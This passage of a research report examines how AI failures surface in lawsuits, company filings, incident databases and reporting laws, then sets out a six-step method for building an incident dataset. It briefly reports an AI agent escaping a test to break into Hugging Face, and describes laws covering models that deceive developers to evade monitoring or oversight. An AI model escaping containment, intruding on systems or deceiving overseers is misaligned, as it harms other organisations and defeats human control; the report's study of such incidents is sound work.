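Differences in definition can make the overlap between legal records and an incident database misleading. If 30 of the 60 legal records concern copyright or AI washing, they could not match any database entries, because the database would not list them as failures. Similarly, if 80 of the database entries are near misses, they could not have led to lawsuits. Matching errors can also distort the overlap, for example when a complaint leaves out the product's name.

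| Version of the lists | Database | Legal records | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first counted | 200 | 60 | 20 | 600 |
| Without the 30 legal records that describe no failure | 200 | 30 | 20 | 300 |
| Also without the 80 near misses | 120 | 30 | 20 | 180 |
| As first counted, but the researcher overlooks 5 matches | 200 | 60 | 15 | 800 |

The 180 in the third row is an estimate of only those failures that did enough harm for someone to sue. None of the four totals includes failures that could not have appeared on any of the lists. For example, if hiring software slightly favours younger applicants and nobody ever compares the pass rates, that failure is not counted.

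Much better coverage is possible for some kinds of event. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. At least ten other systems supplement the main one, and people can fairly easily agree on whether a plane hit a bird. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for AI. The study that searched company filings for 307 AIID incidents supplies only part of the data needed for one, because it started from the database and did not compile a separate list of failures from the filings.

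### Does fear of lawsuits stop companies from writing things down?

Some failures are missing from both sources because no one wrote them down. McGregor, who began work on the AIID in 2018, expected companies and governments to share their own incident data. Eight years later they largely have not, and he thinks companies hold back mainly because they fear liability.

An incident record describes a harm and its cause, both of which someone suing over a product has to prove. McGregor expects the pressure to grow because in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits are pending.

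McGregor bases this on long experience and many conversations rather than a count of records that companies chose not to make. The scarcity of official responses in the AIID fits his argument, but a company might also stay silent to avoid bad publicity or protect trade secrets. Fear of a lawsuit could explain the missing accuracy tests in Idaho and, allegedly, at Rite Aid, but carelessness would explain them equally well.

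The opposing view is that lawsuits force companies to disclose failures. The Benavides case supports this, since the public would probably never have learned about the missing crash data if the victims had not sued Tesla. Liability can also give companies a reason to keep good records, because a company accused of negligence will want to show the jury that it tested its product.

A lawsuit can reveal a great deal about one failure and still make later failures harder to study, because discovery reaches only documents that exist. Engineers at other companies who see the lawsuit may discuss their next failure by phone instead of in writing. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but they rarely punish it for never having written a frank report.

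The incident involving OpenAI's agents is a test of both legal records and incident databases. On 16 July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. Neither disclosure required a lawsuit.

OpenAI then let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

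California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about the security of its models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state sued in November, arguing that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The lawsuit therefore addresses much the same question that the outside researchers had agreed not to examine. If it reaches discovery, it could reveal more than OpenAI volunteered.

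Other companies can also learn from this that what they publish about an incident may be used against them. Eight other states had already used OpenAI's published account against it in their October complaints. So far there is no clear sign that this kind of pressure has stopped OpenAI's competitors from disclosing incidents. Anthropic published a new set on 9 October, nine days after the FTC confirmed that it was investigating the company, but Anthropic was about to sell shares, which gave it a separate legal reason to disclose them.

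McGregor recommends that a company's own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements, so that engineers learn from a failure without creating new evidence against the company. He does not propose limiting lawsuits. His approach might well make products safer, but it would probably also leave researchers with less to read, because US law keeps many communications between a company and its lawyers confidential, though not the underlying facts.

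### Mandatory reporting

A legal duty to report failures could fill some of these gaps if it covered the right events and let people outside the government read the reports. None of the main laws and proposals does both.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What companies must report | Are the reports public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception involving the most advanced models | No, only anonymised yearly summaries |
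| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Serious incidents | No general duty to publish them |
| H.R. 9333 | Bill in Congress | Nothing, because reporting would be voluntary | Undecided |
| SEC's cyber-incident rule | In force since December 2023 | Cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors | Yes |

#### California

Under California's SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, at minimum a bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois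 use the same definition in their laws.

In the Hugging Face attack, an AI system escaped from a test and broke into another company. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might meet parts of the fourth definition in California's law on serious AI incidents, but probably not the part about catastrophe. A state official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", so the law did not require a report. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer has to report only if the model was deceptive and the risk had grown, although the state often needs a report to find out whether either is true. Even when a report is required, it has to include little more than a date and a short description.

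The public cannot obtain the reports because they are exempt from California's public records law (relevant section reproduced by Counsel Stack), but legislators may receive redacted versions (CalMatters, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries once a year (National Law Review). The first is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

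That summary may contain very few incidents, or none. A zero could mean either that no incident qualified or that companies did not report the ones that did. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

California's rules may soon change. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The governor ordered new safety rules in September (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026), and in November his office released the next steps towards mandatory standards. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

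#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines reportable incidents more broadly than California's SB 53. Serious incidents under the Act include violations of fundamental rights as well as deaths and major damage, so discrimination by software that screens job applicants could qualify. That would be nearly impossible under SB 53. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include such software, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, though they can send an incomplete report first and add details later.

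In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. They report to the Commission's AI Office, which has to protect confidential information. The office can share some of that information with governments outside the EU that sign a confidentiality agreement, but researchers would see only what the Commission decides to publish.

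#### Two federal bills

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), the version of the bill that lawmakers considered in June 2026, would have the federal standards agency NIST set up a national database of AI flaws. Companies and others could contribute, but no one would have to report anything. The database could include flaws that have not harmed anyone, such as near misses and problems that have not yet caused a failure. For actual incidents, NIST would only bring people together to define terms and judge whether voluntary tracking is worth the cost. The bill leaves some questions for later, including when to make a report public.

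McGregor likes the bill because it starts with voluntary steps and with security, where governments have experience and companies are less worried about liability. But voluntary schemes depend on companies wanting to take part. Wei and Heim describe two that NASA runs. The aviation scheme has received over two million reports since 1975, helped by a promise that, with some exceptions, the regulator will not use them to punish anyone. A railway version attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. AI developers compete fiercely and share little about their models, so their participation could easily be closer to the railways'.

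A rival bill, H.R. 9477, would require developers of designated models to report dangerous activity, including attempts to evade human oversight, to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to Capitol Releases. This requirement could have covered the Hugging Face attack. The bill went to a House committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

#### The SEC's precedent

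The SEC's cybersecurity rule is the only one of these that produces public reports of individual incidents. A listed company must file an 8-K within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, and it may not unreasonably delay that decision after discovering the incident. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details that would hamper the company's response.

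An AI version of this rule would produce prompt, public reports, but only of material incidents. Companies specifically reported only 4 of those 307 AIID incidents in their filings, and most of the others would probably still not count as material. Privately held developers would not have to report at all.

#### What reporting laws have achieved elsewhere

Research on data breaches suggests that mandatory reporting can help. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that consumers made about 10% fewer complaints of identity theft where companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general. The study also shows that the definition of a reportable breach matters. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. After states closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13%.

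Wei and Heim also warn that one reporting system can seldom serve both learning and punishment, because people report less when their reports can be used against them. Reports under SB 53, for example, are exempt from public records requests, but that exemption does not by itself stop a plaintiff from demanding the company's own copy in a lawsuit. The company's lawyers would still have reason to keep the report as short as the law allows, and outside researchers could not read it.

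## How to build a usable dataset from these records

Until reporting laws produce public accounts of individual AI failures, researchers have to assemble their own from filings, orders and court papers. Two or three people could do it in six steps, mostly with free sources. An invented event illustrates each step.

Norvale Power, a listed electricity company, uses a program called BillSense to estimate a household's consumption when a meter reading is missing. BillSense, which Norvale buys from Carrow Software, learns from past readings. After an update on 6 March 2023, thousands of customers get bills for about twice what they used. Ten of them sue, a state regulator investigates, and Norvale mentions the problem in a quarterly report.

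### Step 1: collect the documents

The main places to look for federal case files are PACER, the courts' paid system, and RECAP, a free archive of material copied from PACER.

| Source | Cost in December 2026 | What it holds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDGAR | Free | Company filings since the mid-1990s, searchable by word since 2001 | Most privately held companies |
| Maastricht extraction tool | Free | Sentences from 10-Ks, by keyword and section | Quarterly and current reports |
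| GovInfo | Free | Opinions from selected federal courts, mostly since 2004 | Complaints, exhibits, state courts |
| CourtListener | Free, or $10 to $100 a month for heavier use | Over nine million state and federal decisions | Some minor decisions |
| RECAP | Part of CourtListener | Dockets of nearly every federal case, with some of the documents | Documents that nobody has bought |
| PACER | 10 cents a page, free up to $30 a quarter | Federal case files that are not sealed | State courts |
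| Agency sites | Free | Recall reports, complaints, orders | Investigations closed without a case |

EDGAR is the easiest of these sources to use, and scripts can make up to ten requests a second. But according to the SEC's *Accessing EDGAR Data*, the agency sometimes removes or corrects a filing at the company's request, for instance because it contained sensitive information. A team should therefore save its own copy of everything it relies on.

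The Maastricht tool saves time on 10-Ks. The user enters keywords, companies and years, and gets a spreadsheet of matching sentences. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues built the tool on Edgar-Crawler, an open-source program that downloads filings and splits them into sections. They designed it for annual reports, so it would not find Norvale's quarterly report.

Free Law Project runs both CourtListener and RECAP. Its *Legal Data Resources* puts CourtListener's coverage at more than 99% of published US decisions that set precedent. Searching by citation can still fail for cases since about 2018 because CourtListener may have the decision but not yet its citation, according to Free Law Project's *I can't find something when I search CourtListener. Help?* Searching by party name is safer.

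RECAP has hundreds of millions of docket entries (the lines in a court's list of what happened in a case) but only millions of documents. Many of the documents come from about 30,000 people whose browser extension copies whatever they buy from PACER into the archive. Many of these users are journalists, so the collection favors newsworthy cases, as Free Law Project acknowledges. The record of a famous chatbot lawsuit will probably be complete, while those of the suits against Norvale may be little more than lists of entries. Opinions are less of a problem, because PACER provides them for free and RECAP collects them every night.

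Since May 2026, anyone with a CourtListener account has been able to query its PACER data by script, which used to require special permission. In *Full CourtListener Data Access via API Now Included with Membership*, Whiston (2026) announced this change and a cut in the default limit from 5,000 requests an hour to 125 a day for free accounts and 300 a day for the $10 membership. At one request per docket, checking 3,000 dockets would take 24 days with a free account or ten with the membership. Academics with a .edu address get a free membership, but Free Law Project excludes large or funded organisations from this kind of access, so a well-funded safety institute would need a separate arrangement.

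PACER can cost less than its price of 10 cents a page suggests, because the charge for a single document is capped at $3, except for transcripts, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. Fees are waived for users who owe $30 or less in a quarter, which covers ten long complaints or one 300-page trial transcript. Users who exceed $30 pay the full amount, so spreading purchases over several quarters can save money. On 1 January 2027 the price rises to 12 cents a page and the threshold to $40, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Nevada's *Temporary PACER Fee Update* (2026). This raises the number of free pages slightly, from 300 to 333.

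The worst gap is in state trial courts, where the families' suits over ChatGPT are pending. CourtListener has begun to collect state dockets, but its operator, Free Law Project, planned to cover only the high and appellate courts of the five most populous states in 2026. A researcher has to get trial court records from each court separately. Regulators have no common search either, so the researcher also has to check NHTSA, the FTC, the SEC and the state attorneys general one by one.

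Disputes over evidence are hard to find even in federal court, because judges often settle them in interim orders that nobody indexes well. Cen and colleagues used commercial research tools that search by meaning. They started with broad phrases such as "requested access to training data" and then narrowed them. Yu and Hutson considered the big commercial legal databases too expensive to use.

For Norvale, the team downloads the company's filings from 2022 onwards and gets the order from the regulator's website. RECAP has six of the ten complaints. The fees for the other four on PACER come to $12, which PACER waives because the total is below its billing threshold.

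### Step 2: filter them

Norvale never uses the words "artificial intelligence". Its quarterly report blames "our estimated billing software", and most of the complaints refer to "the algorithm". A search needs at least four groups of terms:

- names for the technology, such as "machine learning", "neural network" and "chatbot"
- older or plainer names, such as "algorithm", "automated decision", "predictive model" and "risk score"
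- product names, such as "Autopilot", "nH Predict" and, here, "BillSense"
- words for failure, such as "error", "malfunction", "inaccurate" and "incorrect"

Searches for the plainer names, such as "algorithm", return many irrelevant results unless a word for failure must appear nearby. By default, EDGAR looks for all the search words anywhere in the document, and in a 200-page report they may have nothing to do with each other. Typing *algorithm NEAR(15) error* limits the results to documents where the two words are within 15 words of each other. The SEC's *Full-Text Search Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* say that wildcards do not work in combined searches, so "algorithms" and "algorithmic" each need their own search.

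One document can also lead to another. A complaint against Norvale names BillSense, and a search for that name finds a contract, attached to an old filing, that describes how the program learns from past readings. Without the contract, the team could not be sure that BillSense is an AI system. The quarterly report contains none of the search terms, so the team finds it only by reading everything Norvale filed in the six months after the first lawsuit.

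Filters can also remove relevant records. Yu and Hutson's rule that AI must come up in the first ten pages removes many passing references, but it would also remove an opinion that first describes the software on page 12. Of the passages that Allmendinger and colleagues extracted from risk factors, 2,367 of 7,495 (32%) disclosed a type of AI risk, compared with 231 of 9,974 (2%) from 8-Ks and their foreign equivalents. A team interested in actual failures still has to read the 8-Ks, because companies announce write-downs there.

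#### Estimating what the search got wrong

A search can return irrelevant documents or miss relevant ones. Precision is the share of its results that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that it finds. Most studies check only precision, because that only requires reading some of the results.

Suppose the team's search returns 600 of 20,000 court opinions. The team reads 200 of the 600, chosen at random, and finds that 120 are relevant. Precision is 60%, so about 360 of the 600 are relevant. The team then reads 500 of the 19,400 opinions that the search did not return and finds that 3, or 0.6%, are relevant, which suggests about 116 relevant opinions among the 19,400.

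recall ≈ 360 ÷ (360 + 116) ≈ 76%

Because the estimate rests on only three documents, the 95% confidence interval for the share of relevant opinions in the rejected pile is wide, from about 0.12% to 1.7%, which puts recall between roughly 52% and 94%. The team can get a more precise estimate by reading more of the rejected opinions that contain words like "software" or "automated", where most of the misses probably are, and fewer of the rest. It must then estimate the misses in each group separately and add them up.

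An easier check is to compare the team's search results with a list that someone else compiled. For lawsuits, the team could use the George Washington University database that Fattah and colleagues maintain. If 50 of its cases fit the team's definition and the team's own search found 35 of them, recall is about 70%. This check relies on overlap and has the same weakness as the two-list estimate of total failures. Cases that reach the database's editors are probably easier than average to find, so recall for obscure cases is likely to be lower.

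### Step 3: code each claim

Norvale's quarterly report contains both an admission about the software and a summary of the plaintiffs' allegations. The team therefore needs two linked sheets, one with a row for each event and one with a row for each claim about an event.

| Field | What to enter | Norvale |
|---|---|---|
| System | Its name and what it does | BillSense, estimates electricity use |
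| Version | Release number, or a date if there is none | Release of 6 March 2023 |
| Developer | Who made it | Carrow Software |
| Deployer | Who used it | Norvale Power |
| Failure type | What the system did wrong | Estimates about twice actual use |
| Cause | Why, and according to whom | Some past readings counted twice, according to Norvale |
| Harm | Who was affected, how, and how many | Customers overcharged, number disputed; 31 homes cut off, according to the regulator |
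| Dates | Start, discovery, first public record, fix | 6 March, disputed, 24 April, 2 May 2023 |

The claims sheet records each claim's evidential status, the exact passage, its page number and the document's identification number, so anyone who doubts an entry can check it quickly.

| Claim | Document | Evidential status |
|---|---|---|
| BillSense overcharged 20,000 customers | Ten complaints, April to July 2023 | Allegation |
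| An update led to 8,200 wrong bills | Quarterly report, August 2023 | Admission |
| Managers knew by 20 March 2023 | Regulator's settled order, February 2024 | Regulator's assertion |
| Norvale was negligent to install the update untested | Jury verdict, May 2025 | Finding |

Failure, cause and harm need separate fields because they vary independently. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses both before and after its recall, but for different reasons. The same fault can also do very different amounts of harm, depending on whether someone notices it in time.

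Many researchers sort AI harms with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which has seven domains and about two dozen subdomains. The Maastricht team used it for company filings, and the AI Incident Database uses it too, so adding its labels makes it easier to compare a dataset with theirs. The labels are too coarse to use alone, since BillSense would go under "lack of capability or robustness" and so might a car that hits a gate.

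The dataset also needs a rule for missing information. In one of their prompts, Yu and Hutson told the language model to leave a field empty if the information was missing and "do NOT guess". They were right to rule out guessing, but an empty cell could also mean that nobody has looked yet, so "not stated" and "not checked" are better entries.

### Step 4: link documents about the same event

One failure can lead to ten complaints, a quarterly report, an order and a verdict. Each document keeps its own number, and all of them share an event number. A reasonable rule is to link two documents if they concern the same system, the same deployer and overlapping dates, unless they describe different causes.

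Official identifiers do much of the work:

- EDGAR gives every company a permanent number, the CIK, which survives a change of name. Facebook's old filings and Meta's new ones share one.
- Each filing has its own accession number. Its first ten digits identify whoever submitted the filing, often an agent that works for many companies, so nobody should use them to group filings by company.
- Each lawsuit has a docket number, and an order that merges several lawsuits normally lists theirs. From any opinion on GovInfo, a reader can get to the others in the same case, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Florida's *FLSB Court Opinions*.

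EDGAR's search index returns a separate result for each matching document, so a filing that contains the search phrase in three exhibits would appear three times, according to edgar.tools, a service built on SEC data.

Different complaints can also repeat the same claim. Nine of the ten complaints against Norvale copied the figure of 20,000 from the first, so the team records it as one allegation with nine copies.

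The opposite error is to merge too much. The San Francisco court brought 12 ChatGPT lawsuits together for convenience, but they concern different users and conversations, so they should stay separate events, with a note that they may share a cause. Repeat failures should also be separate events. In January 2024 BillSense overcharges another 400 Norvale customers, this time because it misreads the units from a new type of meter. The team gives this failure a new event number and links it to the first as "same system, after a fix".

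### Step 5: check the coding

A language model can do the first pass through thousands of documents, but the quality of its labels depends on the prompts. Yu and Hutson published theirs. In one, they tell the model to read the entire case, but the template includes only the title and a short summary from an earlier step, so the labels could not reflect anything the summary left out. In another, they require the model to classify each party as owning AI, using it or being affected by it, but none of these categories fits the SEC when it sues a company.

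The model should get the full text, be allowed to answer "not stated" or "none of these", and copy out the passage that supports each answer. A simple script can then check that the passage appears in the document, which catches invented quotations but not misunderstood ones.

Next, two people code a random sample of perhaps 100 records, without seeing the model's answers or each other's. They use Cohen's kappa to measure how well they agree:

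κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the question is whether a document describes a failure that has actually happened, as opposed to one that could.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 30 | 10 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 50 |

1. They agree on 30 + 50 = 80 of the 100 records, so observed agreement is 0.80.
2. Each says yes 40% of the time. If they answered at random at those rates, both would say yes in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of cases and both would say no in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Chance agreement is 0.52.
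3. κ = (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58.

Now suppose the question is whether the failure followed a software update, which few documents mention. Both coders say yes for 2 records and no for 90, and they split on the other 8, four each way. They agree 92% of the time, but because each says no 94% of the time, they would agree about 89% of the time by chance, and kappa is only 0.29. A team that reported only the 92% would hide the coders' disagreement on 8 of the 10 records that at least one of them marked yes.

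Coders should calculate kappa separately for each field, since they may agree easily on the deployer and hardly at all on the cause. A low kappa usually means the coding rule for that field is unclear. The coders then discuss their disagreements, rewrite the rule and test it on a fresh sample. Once they agree, they can compare the model's answers with theirs.

Small samples make kappa unreliable. Allmendinger and colleagues used two language models as coders, which reached a kappa of 0.84 on how companies had revised their disclosures. They coded only 29 passages for this, so one more disagreement would have lowered kappa by about 0.05. The second model also rechecked every passage the first had marked as disclosing an AI risk, plus a tenth of all passages from current reports. Rechecking accepted passages finds false positives but not misses, so a team should also recheck a sample of rejected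 passages from annual and quarterly reports.

High agreement does not prove that the answers are right, because two models may make the same mistake. Yu and Hutson's question with three permitted answers had a kappa of 0.84, even though some parties fitted none of the three.

In the Norvale case, the model labels the figure of 20,000 customers an admission because it appears in the company's own quarterly report. Both human coders notice that the sentence begins "Plaintiffs allege". The team adds a rule that a company does not admit an allegation by repeating it, and reruns the model on every legal proceedings section.

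### Step 6: keep it up to date

A free CourtListener account can follow five dockets by email, and members can follow as many as they like. GovInfo can list every opinion added or changed since a given date, according to the Government Publishing Office, which runs it. EDGAR lists new filings almost at once. Checking all three every quarter is enough for most purposes.

The quickest way to review company filings is to have software compare each risk factor with the previous version and show only the sentences that changed. In February 2023 Norvale wrote that its estimated bills "could be inaccurate", and a year later that they "have been inaccurate". The team records the change as a new claim with its own date, not as a new event.

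In October 2026 an appeals court sets aside the verdict against Norvale because only the state regulator can hear disputes about electricity bills. The team changes the status of the negligence claim to "finding, set aside" and adds the reason. Marking the claim as refuted would be wrong, because the court did not say that Norvale had been careful. The admission about 8,200 wrong bills stays as it was because it does not depend on the verdict.

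The team should keep the old status in the sheet with its dates. Otherwise nobody could reproduce a study that used the dataset in 2025. If Norvale removes the passage about inaccurate bills from its next 10-K, the team should record the removal but not assume that the software has improved.

### Questions the dataset can answer

With a few hundred entries, a researcher could count how often failures follow an update to a working system, as when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, and how often they come from bad data, as at Unity. These counts would include only failures with a stated cause, so the researcher should also report the share of failures without one.

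**Do fixes last?** The links between events show whether a system failed again after a repair, and whether it failed for the same reason. Norvale's second fault had a new cause, which suggests that the first repair worked but that nobody was testing the program's inputs more generally.

The dataset can also show how long failures stay hidden. Norvale's failure took 49 days to reach the public, from the update to the first lawsuit, and about five months to appear in a company filing. Averaging these delays across events can mislead, because a failure from 2025 can only be in the dataset today if it surfaced within two years. This makes recent delays look shorter than they are. One solution is to include only failures that surfaced within a fixed period, such as 12 months, and compare how many from each year took under three months.

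The most valuable use of the dataset may be helping developers decide what to test. Each well-documented entry describes a situation they can test a new model on before release. Based on Norvale's case, they could feed a billing model duplicate readings to see whether its estimates change. Based on Air Canada's, they could ask a customer service chatbot about a refund and compare its answer with the policy it links to. The famous cases may be in a language model's training data, so testers should change the names and details.

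### Questions it cannot answer

The dataset cannot be used to calculate failure rates, because it leaves out unrecorded failures and the number of times each system worked. Entries could rise from one year to the next because of a new reporting law, a group of lawyers filing many cases, or improvements in the team's search terms.

Even with a count of users, researchers could not rank companies by safety, because companies have different duties to disclose. Waymo has to report defects and crashes involving its cars, but a privately held company whose customers have all agreed to arbitration could have a worse product and no entries in the dataset.
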